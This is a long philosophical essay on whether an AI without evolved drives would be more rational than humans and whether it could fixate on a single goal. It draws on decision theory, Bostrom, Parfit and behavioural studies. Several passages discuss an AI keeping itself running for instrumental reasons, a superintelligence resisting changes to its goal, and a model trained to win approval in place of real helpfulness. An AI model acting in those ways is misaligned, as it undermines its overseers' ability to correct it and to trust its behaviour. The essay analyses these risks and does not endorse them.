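# Would an AI Be More Purely Rational Than Humans, and Could It Fixate on a Single Goal?

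## The two claims and the terms they use

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have long compared the machines they imagine with the human mind, and much of the comparison concerns motives. Hunger, fear, jealousy and boredom often pull people away from what they had planned to do. These tendencies evolved largely because they helped human ancestors survive and reproduce. A machine designed by engineers has no such ancestry, so it would seem to reason without this interference.

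This contrast leads to two claims. The rationality claim is that a standalone AI, one that people build as a separate system, would be more purely rational than a human. The fixation claim is that such an AI could fix on a single goal and pursue it at the expense of everything else. The two claims often appear together, but evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the other.

Both claims rely on the idea of a drive, which is a standing push towards some kind of behaviour, such as hunger or fear. A drive acts without the agent choosing it as a means to anything else.

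### What "standalone" rules out

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge listed several routes to greater-than-human intelligence. In one, computers become superhumanly intelligent by themselves. In another, which he called Intelligence Amplification, people and computers are linked so closely that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. He thought Intelligence Amplification might well be easier, since the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. But a person linked to a computer still has a human brain, and Vinge worried about the "evolutionary baggage" that makes people treat competition as deadly. He suggested that a creature built from scratch might possibly be more benign.

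A copied brain raises the same difficulty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "uploading" to mean scanning a particular brain in fine detail and running the same structures on a computer, preserving memory and personality. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that such a copy might inherit the original person's motives, and might keep some of them even after engineers had made it far more intelligent, though the copying or the later enhancement could corrupt them. Still, nobody could assume that an uploaded person had stopped feeling fear or envy, so an argument based on the absence of evolved drives does not apply to uploads or brain-machine hybrids.

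So "standalone" describes where a system's motives come from, not whether it is isolated. An AI that spends all day talking to people on the internet is still standalone. The most widely used kind of AI today is an awkward case. It learned from an enormous quantity of human writing rather than being copied from a brain, and it counts as standalone under the definition. But the definition does not settle whether a system can acquire human drives from text.

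### Agents and what they want

An agent is anything that selects its actions according to what it expects them to bring about. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. For most people who file a tax return, filing is an instrumental goal, because they do it to avoid the trouble that would follow if they didn't. Survival can be either kind of goal. People usually value staying alive for itself. An artificial agent might not, but it could still have a reason to stay in operation, because its final goal lies in the future and it can do more for that goal if it is still around.

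The word "drive" causes confusion here. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used "basic AI drives" for tendencies that will appear in an advanced system unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and most of what he had in mind was instrumental. Bostrom objects that the term suggests a psychological tug that willpower sometimes resists, and that nobody would normally speak of a "drive" to file taxes. His objection seems right, and it matters because a machine could lack every psychological drive and still act to protect itself for instrumental reasons.

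Real agents want several things at once and have to trade them off. Omohundro's example, in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), is a chess-playing machine whose makers also want it to play checkers, so before each action it must weigh one game against the other. Economists represent these trade-offs with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. Suppose a win at chess has a utility of 3, a win at checkers 2 and a loss at either 0. If the machine has a 50 per cent chance of winning at chess and a 90 per cent chance at checkers, the expected utilities are 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for chess and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for checkers, so an agent that seeks the highest expected utility plays checkers.

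Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. In this sense, a machine is more purely rational than a human if less interferes with its pursuit of its goals. This doesn't imply anything about whether those goals are good or how many it has.

### Why neither claim entails the other

Suppose the games machine has ten hours to play, and an hour of chess is always worth 3 and an hour of checkers always worth 2. The best plan is ten hours of chess. Now suppose each game becomes less rewarding the longer it is played, so that the total value of the time spent on it is the square root of the hours. Ten hours of chess then yield about 3.16, while five hours of each game yield about 4.47 in total, so the best plan is to divide the time equally. Both versions of the machine are perfectly consistent,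 and neither has a drive that interferes with its plans. Only the first sticks to a single game, and this is entirely because the two versions value the games differently.

The second machine has a single goal, getting the highest number, only in the sense that every consistent agent has one, including a woman who balances her family, her work and her cello. In that sense the fixation claim is true but harmless. It is worrying only if it is about the content of the utility function, which consistency doesn't determine. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also leaves the content open, since it holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. People usually cite the thesis to warn that a brilliant machine might want something absurd, but it equally allows for a brilliant machine that wants many things.

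Fixation does not entail rationality either. A gambler can give up his house, his marriage and his sleep for a roulette system that does not work. A machine could conceivably have the single goal of counting the grains of sand on an island, one of Bostrom's examples, yet keep losing count or abandoning each method before it finishes. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) suggested that artificial minds might find it easy to guard against some human errors while running a greater risk of mistakes that "not even the most hapless human would make". Vinge imagined human-like machines with a dedication so one-sided that a person who had it would belong in a mental hospital, which does not suggest pure rationality.

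### The argument in five premises

People seldom write out the reasoning that joins the two claims. Put in its most explicit form, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Human irrationality comes largely from evolved drives.
2. A machine that did not evolve lacks those drives.
3. An agent without such drives pursues its goals more consistently.
4. An agent with one goal and no competing drive has no internal reason to stop.
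5. Advanced AI will be such an agent.

The rationality claim rests on premises 1 to 3, which support only the conclusion that an AI would be more consistent. An agent can pursue its goals consistently but badly because it believes false things or plans poorly. Getting from "more consistent" to "more purely rational" therefore requires an extra assumption about how well the machine predicts and plans. The word "largely" in premise 1 also leaves room for other causes of error. To the extent that people go wrong because they have limited memory and time, removing their hunger and fear would not prevent those errors, and a machine with limits of its own might make similar ones.

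The fixation claim rests on premises 4 and 5. Premise 4 applies only if the AI has a single goal and no competing drives. If premise 2 is true, the AI at least has no evolved drives. But nothing in premises 1 to 3 establishes that it has a single goal. A mind without evolved drives may have one goal, several, or nothing that deserves to be called a goal. This is the weakest step in the argument as people usually present it, because listeners hear that the machine has no distractions and assume, without noticing, that it has a single goal. The argument needs premise 5 to add that claim, and premise 5 needs support of its own.

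Premise 4 also depends on the kind of goal. An agent that wants only to boil one kettle seems to have every reason to stop once the kettle has boiled. People instead fear a monomaniacal AI, one that pursues a single narrow final goal that lasts, can never be satisfied and overrides everything else. An example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that wants as many paperclips as possible.

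The fixation claim is also weaker than premise 5. The fixation claim is that an AI *could* fixate, which requires only that such a machine is possible, whereas premise 5 is that advanced AI *will* be of this kind. The orthogonality thesis supports only the weaker claim. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are logically possible, and does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent machine a goal of their choosing. He offers some support for the stronger claim when he remarks that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand or calculating digits of pi, would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but this remark assumes a builder who sets the goal directly.

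### One premise, comfort and alarm

Both sides of the debate about AI danger use premise 2, that a machine which did not evolve lacks evolved drives. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, uses it to reassure, because a machine without a history of natural selection needs no survival instinct and so has no urge to dominate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superintelligent AI would be lethal, also start from the lack of evolved drives, but they see danger in it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, considers whether a smart AI without any sense of curiosity would add the emotion to itself. On their account, human curiosity is complicated machinery tied to much else in the brain, including the fondness people feel when they see a raccoon fiddling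 with a sealed container. A mind that lacked curiosity might lack that fondness too.

Premise 2 can support both hope and fear because it describes what an AI would lack, and each side picks a different missing trait. Aggression and rivalry are evolved, but so are affection for offspring, loyalty and the capacity to get bored. Within a few lines, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence might serve humanity with no wish to revolt, or might want only paperclips and resist any attempt to change its mind. "For better or worse", he wrote, it need not share human motives. Premise 2 by itself gives no reason to expect one of these machines more than the other.

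Bostrom's 2003 paper contains one of the clearest early statements of the contrast between humans, who have competing drives and often no identifiable top goal, and a machine with a single top goal. He offered this contrast as a reason to build such a machine. An agent whose top goal is friendliness will not deliberately make itself unfriendly, because that would be a loss by its current goal. Humans have competing drives, so they give no such guarantee. Bostrom saw the single goal, which also makes the paperclip machine frightening, as a safety feature provided that the builders chose the goal well.

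### How present systems come by their aims

Whether advanced AI will have one goal depends on how people make it, and developers have moved away from the picture of a designer who writes a goal into a program. The leading systems are now built from language models, which are programs that predict how a piece of text will continue. Developers make them in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the most likely continuation by processing an enormous amount of text. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a moisturiser review that breaks off after "the difference is night and", which a well-trained model completes with "day". Since most of the text is written by people and people appear throughout it, a model that predicts it accurately must learn to simulate human-like characters. Anthropic, the company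 that makes the Claude models, calls these characters personas in its *Persona selection model* and distinguishes them from the AI system that produces them, as one would distinguish Hamlet from the play's text.

In post-training, which comes next, developers train the model further to behave in a wanted way, for instance as a helpful assistant. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, receives a score called the reward, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward, the system's final goal and its utility function are distinct. A utility function describes what an agent's choices aim at. The reward is an outside signal that shapes the agent, and the agent may end up aiming at something else that happened to score well. If Anyone Builds It's *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives an example in which the training data do not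 clearly separate "do what's genuinely helpful" from doing whatever makes a person say that the model was helpful, so a model could learn either.

A finished model can work as an agent when someone gives it tools and a task. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes future systems that would work alone for days or weeks, as a capable employee would, and ask for clarification when they need it. But assigning a system a task doesn't make that task its final goal. An accountant may spend a week on one client's tax return and never think about it again. Similarly, a machine that keeps working on a long job has shown task persistence, which is much weaker than monomania.

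Doubts about premise 5 come from people who otherwise disagree. Amodei counts the idea that models are "monomaniacally focused" among the pessimists' hidden assumptions. The philosopher Maarten Boudry complains, in *What Does AI Want?*, that almost all stories of AI domination assume, without saying so, agents with unitary goals or drives. Yudkowsky and Soares are as pessimistic as anyone, but *If Anyone Builds It* guesses that current AIs are acquiring "strange impulses and instincts", a little like a squirrel's, rather than a single goal, and that a superintelligence made by present methods would probably pass through a stage with many shallow drives. If that guess is right, it would weaken premise 2 as well as premise 5, because training would have given a machine drives without evolution. It would also mean that the danger Yudkowsky and Soares foresee does not depend on the machine having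 had a single goal from the start.

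## What it would mean to be purely rational

Philosophers and economists use the word "rational" for at least four different things. They may mean that someone chooses good means to her ends, that her beliefs fit the evidence, that her ends are themselves reasonable, or that she does well with the limited time and computing power she has. A machine could easily do better than humans by one of these standards and worse by another, so the rationality claim is too simple in placing people and machines on a single scale.

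### Good means and consistent preferences

In *Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Jonathan Way calls people instrumentally rational when they take necessary and effective means to their ends. If a man decides to give up smoking, it is rational for him to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to do nothing. When an agent has several ends and can't be certain of the results, decision theorists ask whether its preferences are consistent with one another.

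In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a set of conditions, or axioms, for preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Leaving home without an umbrella is a lottery in this sense, because it might rain. P ≻ Q means that the agent prefers P to Q, P ~ Q means that it is indifferent between them, and P ≽ Q means that one or the other holds. pP + (1 − p)R is a lottery that gives P with probability p and R otherwise. The axioms below are one standard version, close to the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

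- Completeness: the agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equals. Either P ≽ Q or Q ≽ P.
- Transitivity: the rankings form a consistent order. If P ≽ Q and Q ≽ R, then P ≽ R.
- Continuity: some gamble between the best and the worst of three lotteries is exactly as good as the middle one. If P ≻ Q ≻ R, there is a p between 0 and 1 such that pP + (1 − p)R ~ Q.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two others does not change their order. For every R and every p greater than 0 and up to 1, P ≽ Q if and only if pP + (1 − p)R ≽ pQ + (1 − p)R.

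Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, some utility function u represents them. A lottery P that gives outcomes x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, … has the value V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, and the agent prefers P to another lottery Q, or is indifferent between them, exactly when V(P) ≥ V(Q).

The numbers come from the agent's own choices. Suppose a worker likes a week's holiday best, a single day off second and an ordinary working week least. Give the holiday a utility of 1 and the working week 0. By continuity, she likes some gamble between the holiday and the working week exactly as much as a guaranteed day off. If that gamble gives her a 30 per cent chance of the holiday, the day off has a utility of 0.3. By independence, she can replace the day off with this gamble wherever it appears. Every lottery over these three outcomes then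 reduces to a gamble between the holiday and the working week, and she prefers whichever gives her the greater chance of the holiday. A coin toss between the holiday and the day off has a utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, so she must prefer it to a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the holiday and a 40 per cent chance of the working week.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the choice of numbers for the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer. The theorem shows that the worker chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, but it doesn't imply that she has these numbers in her head or does any arithmetic with them.

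The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent who violates it can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a dollar, and it accepts. It then gives up C and a dollar for B, and finally B and a dollar for A. After three swaps it holds the item it started with and is 3 dollars poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

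The argument is weaker than it looks. The agent loses only if it meets such a trader and considers each offer separately, and an agent that foresaw all three trades might refuse the first. The axioms also apply to preferences at one moment, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the experimental evidence that people violate transitivity mixes up choices at one moment with choices at different moments. A man who pays to swap tea for coffee in the morning and pays to swap back at night has only changed his mind, which doesn't violate transitivity.

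The other axioms are open to doubt too. The encyclopedia describes completeness as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality. A woman choosing between careers in law and music may prefer neither without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra 100 dollars a year in law would make her prefer it, but it may not. Continuity rules out caring infinitely more about one thing than another, as a mother would if she would not accept even a tiny risk to her child's life for any amount of money. Several theories of choice drop independence, largely because people's attitudes to risk don't fit it. So an agent can break an axiom without obviously making a mistake, and satisfying these axioms is an imperfect test even of instrumental rationality.

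### Beliefs that fit the evidence

An agent can have consistent preferences and still hold bad beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probabilities as objective chances. Other theorists treat them as measures of the agent's confidence, and an agent can be confident of almost anything. If it is sure that a fair roulette wheel favours red, it can bet on red all night and lose its savings without violating any of the four axioms.

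The philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) distinguishes what it is rational for a person to do, which depends on his beliefs, from what he has reason to do, which depends on the facts. If Parfit falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to jump. A guest who jumps after smelling smoke and hearing an alarm is more rational than one who jumps on a hunch, because his belief fits his evidence. Philosophers call this fit between belief and evidence epistemic rationality.

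Removing drives might improve a mind's beliefs to the extent that hope and fear distort them, but it wouldn't supply missing evidence. For example, a machine without drives whose only information about a failing bank came from the bank's own brochures would probably recommend opening an account there.

### Whether reason can judge ends

The social theorist Jon Elster called a theory of rationality "thin" if it covers only means and beliefs. *A Plea for Broad Rationality* (2016), a blog post on his distinction, gives the example of a politician who wants to turn a democracy into a dictatorship and spreads fear because it wins him support. By the thin standard, he is rational. Anyone who thinks a fully rational person would not want to be a dictator needs a broader theory, in which ends can also be irrational.

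The view that reason should rule the passions goes back at least to Plato, according to G. J. Mattey's notes on David Hume. Hume attacked this view in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, arguing that a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist or if the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Otherwise, reason can neither justify nor condemn the passion. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...".

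Immanuel Kant held that reason does more than this. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which apply to a person only if he wants a particular thing, from categorical ones, which apply whatever he wants. One version of the categorical imperative requires people to act only on principles they could will as universal laws. Another requires them to treat humanity, in themselves and others, always as an end and never merely as a means. If Kant is right, reason itself gives every rational being at least one end.

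A case from *Reasons and Persons* tests both views. Parfit (1984) imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will feel the pain himself, and he has no belief about Tuesdays that would explain his choice. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

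On Hume's view, this man has made no mistake. None of his beliefs is false, and booking the operation for Tuesday is an effective way to get what he wants. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, quotes Hume's remark that it is no more contrary to reason to prefer "even my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater", which describes the man almost exactly. The axioms also allow his preference, because a utility function can assign zero weight to pain on future Tuesdays.

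It isn't clear that the man violates Kant's principles. There is no contradiction in a world where everyone has their operations on Tuesdays. He comes closer to violating the requirement to treat oneself as an end, since he shows so little regard for himself on Tuesdays. But Kant most wanted people to respect the capacity to reason and to set ends, and a painful operation need not damage that capacity. So a philosopher can hold that reason supplies some ends without having shown that it rules out every strange one.

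Parfit considers the man's preference irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason, since the fact that the agony will be on a Tuesday is no reason to choose it. He compares him with a man who cares equally about everything in the next 12 months and half as much about everything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months' time over two weeks in 11 months' time, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Many people care less about a pain the further away it is. Parfit allows that this may be defensible, but he finds it hard to defend an arbitrary line, whether at midnight on Monday or after 12 months.

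A follower of Hume could answer that most people care about when pain happens. In one of Parfit's examples, a patient wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether he has had his operation. Either he suffered for ten hours yesterday and a drug has made him forget it, or he will suffer for one hour later today. Most people in his place would hope for the ten hours yesterday, and few would call this irrational. If it can be rational to prefer much more pain because it is in the past, we need a reason why a Tuesday is different. Parfit's explanation, that the line between Tuesdays and other days is arbitrary, seems right. But it depends on a judgement about what is worth caring about, and Hume denied that reason could make such judgements.

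There is also a criticism of the man that Hume could accept. On Monday he would pay to move a mild operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, even if the move made it agonising. On Tuesday morning he would pay to move it back. He ends up with the operation he started with and has paid twice, although his preferences satisfy the axioms at each moment. The blog post *examples of irrational desires* (2007) makes the stronger claim that a set of desires would be more coherent if it treated Tuesdays like other days. That may be true in the everyday sense of "coherent", but the axioms don't require treating Tuesdays that way.

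If Hume is right, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips can be perfectly rational. Even if Parfit is right and that goal may be open to rational criticism, the machine could still be extremely good at making paperclips, so Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would survive. Someone who hopes that a purely rational machine would see that its goal was pointless and give it up has to show that reason can condemn goals and that the machine would be rational in that demanding sense. The machine's lack of evolved drives doesn't help establish either claim.

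### Limits of time and computation

Even a mind with reasonable ends has to work out what to do, and the standard theory leaves out the effort this takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate that digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. The theory requires agents to act on every logical consequence of what they know, which no person or real machine can do.

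The economist Herbert Simon based another account of rationality, which he called bounded rationality, on such limits. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) observed that the classical theory requires an agent to assign a definite value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes and, in many versions, know their probabilities. Simon found no evidence that people do this, or could, when a choice is at all complex. Instead, they often look for an option that is good enough. The standard for good enough, which psychologists call an aspiration level, tends to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

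Simon's example of selling a house shows how much easier it is to look for a good option than for the best one. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The best minimum price for each day equals what he can expect to receive by waiting, but to calculate it he needs the probabilities of the offers on all later days. A seller without this information can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. Simon also tried a similar method on two positions from the middle of a chess game. Eight moves by each player allow roughly 10²⁴ legal sequences, but by looking for a good move instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100.

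Simon was writing mainly about people and organisations, but his argument also applies to machines. Whether a "pure" reasoner could exist on a finite machine depends on the problem. A program for noughts and crosses can store the best reply to every position, so it never makes a mistake and needs little computation. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has received. They argue that no such agent is possible in a non-trivial environment. It wouldn't have to know everything, but it would have to finish its calculations before the situation changed, and no real program can reliably do that.

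A chess program that searched every line of play to the end of the game would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. The program could first calculate how long to think, but that calculation also takes time, and Russell and Subramanian note that it is often harder than the original problem.

Their solution is to judge whole programs instead of individual decisions. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine can run has a higher expected utility, given the situations the machine may face and their probabilities. Such a program always exists, because a finite machine can hold only finitely many programs. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, and at least one of them must play tournament chess as well as any of the others.

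The computer scientist Sanmay Das points out, however, that designing a bounded-optimal agent is typically itself intractable, and that what counts as optimal depends on which problems the designer expects the agent to face. If the designer expects the wrong ones, the "best" program may do badly.

The best program for a limited machine may also look unimpressive, because the most accurate reasoning can take too long to be worth using. In an example of Russell and Subramanian's, an agent has three methods for making a decision. One takes 2 seconds and produces a decision worth 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and produces one worth 0.5, and the most accurate takes 7 seconds and produces one worth 0.7. The agent must act at a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and it earns nothing if no method has finished. The most accurate method has a 30 per cent chance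 of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second method has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better.

### Which sense the rationality claim needs

To be more purely rational than humans, an AI would need instrumental rationality, and also some epistemic rationality if "more rational" means "more likely to succeed". Its ends wouldn't have to be reasonable.

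"Purely" also can't mean "perfectly", because no finite machine is perfectly rational in a complicated world. At most, the claim can reasonably mean that a machine would come closer to the best its resources allow than a human does with theirs. This is different from performing better than a human. Suppose the agent with three methods moves to a computer that runs twice as fast. The most accurate method now takes 3.5 seconds and is worth 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455. If the agent keeps using the method that suited the old computer, which now takes 2.5 seconds, it gets only 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. That is well above 0.25, the best it could achieve on the old computer, but it is no longer making the best possible use of its time. In the same way, an AI could beat people at chess, programming or investment because it has more speed and memory, while using those resources less well than people use theirs.

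## Whether evolved drives make humans irrational

The argument's first premise is that human irrationality comes largely from evolved drives. The most obvious evidence is how often people fail to do what they planned. For example, a man decides on Sunday to save part of his wages, but on Friday evening he spends them all. If he still thinks on Friday that he ought to save the money, philosophers call this weakness of will: acting against one's own judgement of what would be best.

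### Impulse and delay

Psychologists study impulsive choice by offering people a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which is called discounting. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* gives one formula for discounting, V = A/(1 + kD), where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, V is what the reward is worth to the person now, and k is how steeply the person discounts.

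Suppose a woman has a k of 0.2 per day. For her, 80 dollars in ten days are worth 80/(1 + 0.2 × 10) = 26.7 dollars now, so she would rather have 50 dollars today. If both delays are 30 days longer, the 50 dollars are worth 50/(1 + 0.2 × 30) = 7.1 dollars and the 80 dollars are worth 80/(1 + 0.2 × 40) = 8.9 dollars, so she plans to wait for the 80. But when the 50 dollars are a little under 12 days away, both rewards are worth 15 dollars to her, and from then on she prefers the 50. This is a steep rate of discounting, but a more patient person would show the same reversal over longer delays.

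The reversal depends on the shape of the discount curve. Economists' standard formula is exponential, V = Ae^(−kD), where e is about 2.718, so each extra day removes the same proportion of a reward's value. Adding 30 days to both delays multiplies both values by the same number, so whichever reward was better stays better. Under the first formula, which is hyperbolic, the woman discounts an immediate reward by 20 per cent a day but a reward 30 days away by only about 3 per cent a day.

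*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* uses this difference to separate impulsivity from inconsistency. Impulsivity is a high discount rate, while inconsistency is a rate that changes with the delay. A man who discounts exponentially at 0.2 per day takes the 50 dollars today, and would also choose it if both rewards were a month further off. He is very impatient but never breaks a plan, so a strong pull towards immediate reward isn't enough to make someone inconsistent.

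This weakens some of the evidence for the premise. According to *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, people with high hyperbolic discount rates are more likely to behave in many unhealthy ways, and researchers have widely proposed that hyperbolic discounting is why people abandon long-term plans for an immediate reward. But a high rate could lead someone to drink heavily even if he had never planned to drink less.

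Some evidence suggests that bodily feelings contribute to impatience. *Reduced Sensitivity to Sooner Reward During Intertemporal Decision-Making Following Insula Damage* found that patients with damage to the insula, a part of the brain that registers the state of the body, were less sensitive to the sooner reward. Yet the hyperbolic formula still fitted the choices of every group in the study better than the exponential one, so the damage doesn't seem to have made the patients' discounting consistent.

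Weakness of will in the strict sense is better evidence for the premise. The woman in the example has changed her mind by the time she takes the 50 dollars, whereas a smoker may light a cigarette while still believing he shouldn't. The formula gives each reward only one value at a time, so it can't represent this conflict. A craving is the natural explanation, and a mind without cravings presumably wouldn't have the problem.

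### Errors without an impulse

Other errors involve no craving. In an experiment from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between Programme A, which would save 200 people, and Programme B, which had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose A.

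Another group of 155 read the same story with the programmes described by the number of deaths. Under Programme C, 400 people would die. Under Programme D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time only 22 per cent chose the certain outcome and 78 per cent chose the gamble, even though C and D are the same programmes as A and B, respectively.

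Each student saw only one description, so none gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. In a much larger survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, 66 per cent chose the certain option when it was described by lives saved and 37 per cent when it was described by deaths. That gap is smaller but still large, and *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* calls the effect reliable, noting that hundreds of papers have reported it.

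A critic could object that "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, so the two descriptions might not mean quite the same thing to a reader. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems avoids this objection. They asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- a certain gain of 240 dollars, or a 25 per cent chance of gaining 1,000
- a certain loss of 750 dollars, or a 75 per cent chance of losing 1,000

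Most people took the certain gain and gambled on the loss, and 73 per cent did both. Together, these choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning 240 dollars and a 75 per cent chance of losing 760. The opposite pair, which only 3 per cent chose, gives the same chances of winning 250 dollars or losing 750, so it is 10 dollars better either way. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the combined amounts, all of them chose the better pair.

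Tversky and Kahneman explain these results with prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and losses matter more than gains of the same size. The dread of losses may itself be an evolved emotion, as a defender of the premise could reply, but that doesn't explain all the errors. In another problem, a shopper is buying a jacket and a calculator for 140 dollars in total and learns that the calculator is 5 dollars cheaper at a shop 20 minutes' drive away. When the calculator cost 15 dollars, 68 per cent of people said they would make the trip, but only 29 per cent said so when it cost 125 dollars, although the trip saved the same amount.

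It is hard to see what drive could cause this. Tversky and Kahneman compare such errors to how one mountain can look taller than another from one side of a valley and shorter from the other. The tendency may well have evolved, as eyesight did, but neither is a drive. People also can't guard against it as they can against temptation. Ulysses knew that he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them, so he asked his crew to tie him to the mast. But someone who reads about 200 lives saved usually doesn't realise that she would choose differently if the same outcomes were described another way.

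### Patients who lose an emotional signal

The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a low, central area at the front of the brain. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) describes these patients as having largely intact intelligence but impaired emotional reactions, and as making poor decisions. If emotions mainly caused errors, losing some of their emotional reactions should have improved the patients' decisions.

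The Iowa Gambling Task was designed to measure this problem in a laboratory. A player receives 2,000 dollars in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a loss. The player doesn't know when the losses will come or when the game will end. Decks A and B pay twice as much per card as C and D but lose money overall. The table shows the results of the first ten cards in each deck and how often two groups of healthy players chose each deck in a later experiment.

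| Deck | Win per card (dollars) | Losses in ten cards (dollars) | Net result (dollars) | Average choices, original questions | Average choices, detailed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | five, totalling 1,250 | −250 | 14.4 | 14.5 |
| B | 100 | one of 1,250 | −250 | 27.0 | 22.0 |
| C | 50 | five of 50 | +250 | 30.7 | 31.0 |
| D | 50 | one of 250 | +250 | 28.0 | 32.6 |

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara and colleagues measured how well the players' skin conducted electricity, which increases when emotion makes a person sweat. They also paused the game periodically to ask what the players knew. Healthy players began to react seconds before choosing a risky card, and they began to prefer the good decks before they could say which decks were good. The patients reacted after winning or losing but not before choosing, and they kept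 returning to the bad decks. Several worked out which decks were bad and still chose from them.

The researchers explain this with the somatic marker hypothesis. A somatic marker is a feeling that a person has learned from experience to associate with a predicted outcome. It discourages choices that the person expects to turn out badly and encourages those they expect to turn out well, and it can do this without the person being aware of it. According to the hypothesis, the patients knew enough to choose well but lacked the feeling that normally helps people act on what they know.

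In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, the psychologists Maia and McClelland (2004) challenged the claim that healthy players choose well before they know why. They repeated the game with 20 healthy players who answered the original questions and 20 who answered more detailed ones, such as how much they expected to win or lose from each deck on average. Answers to the detailed questions showed that most players knew a good deal about the decks early in the game. That knowledge could explain their good choices without an unconscious feeling. Maia and McClelland also suggested a simpler explanation for the patients' choices. The bad decks look better at first, and such patients sometimes have trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay.

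Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis is about whether an emotional signal is present, regardless of what the player consciously knows. They also argued that a player needs a "stop" signal to abandon a choice, and that this signal is itself emotional. The first reply seems fair, because Maia and McClelland tested no patients and measured no skin responses, so their results can't explain why a patient would choose from a deck he knows is bad. The second makes the hypothesis harder to test, because it makes the main rival explanation part of the hypothesis.

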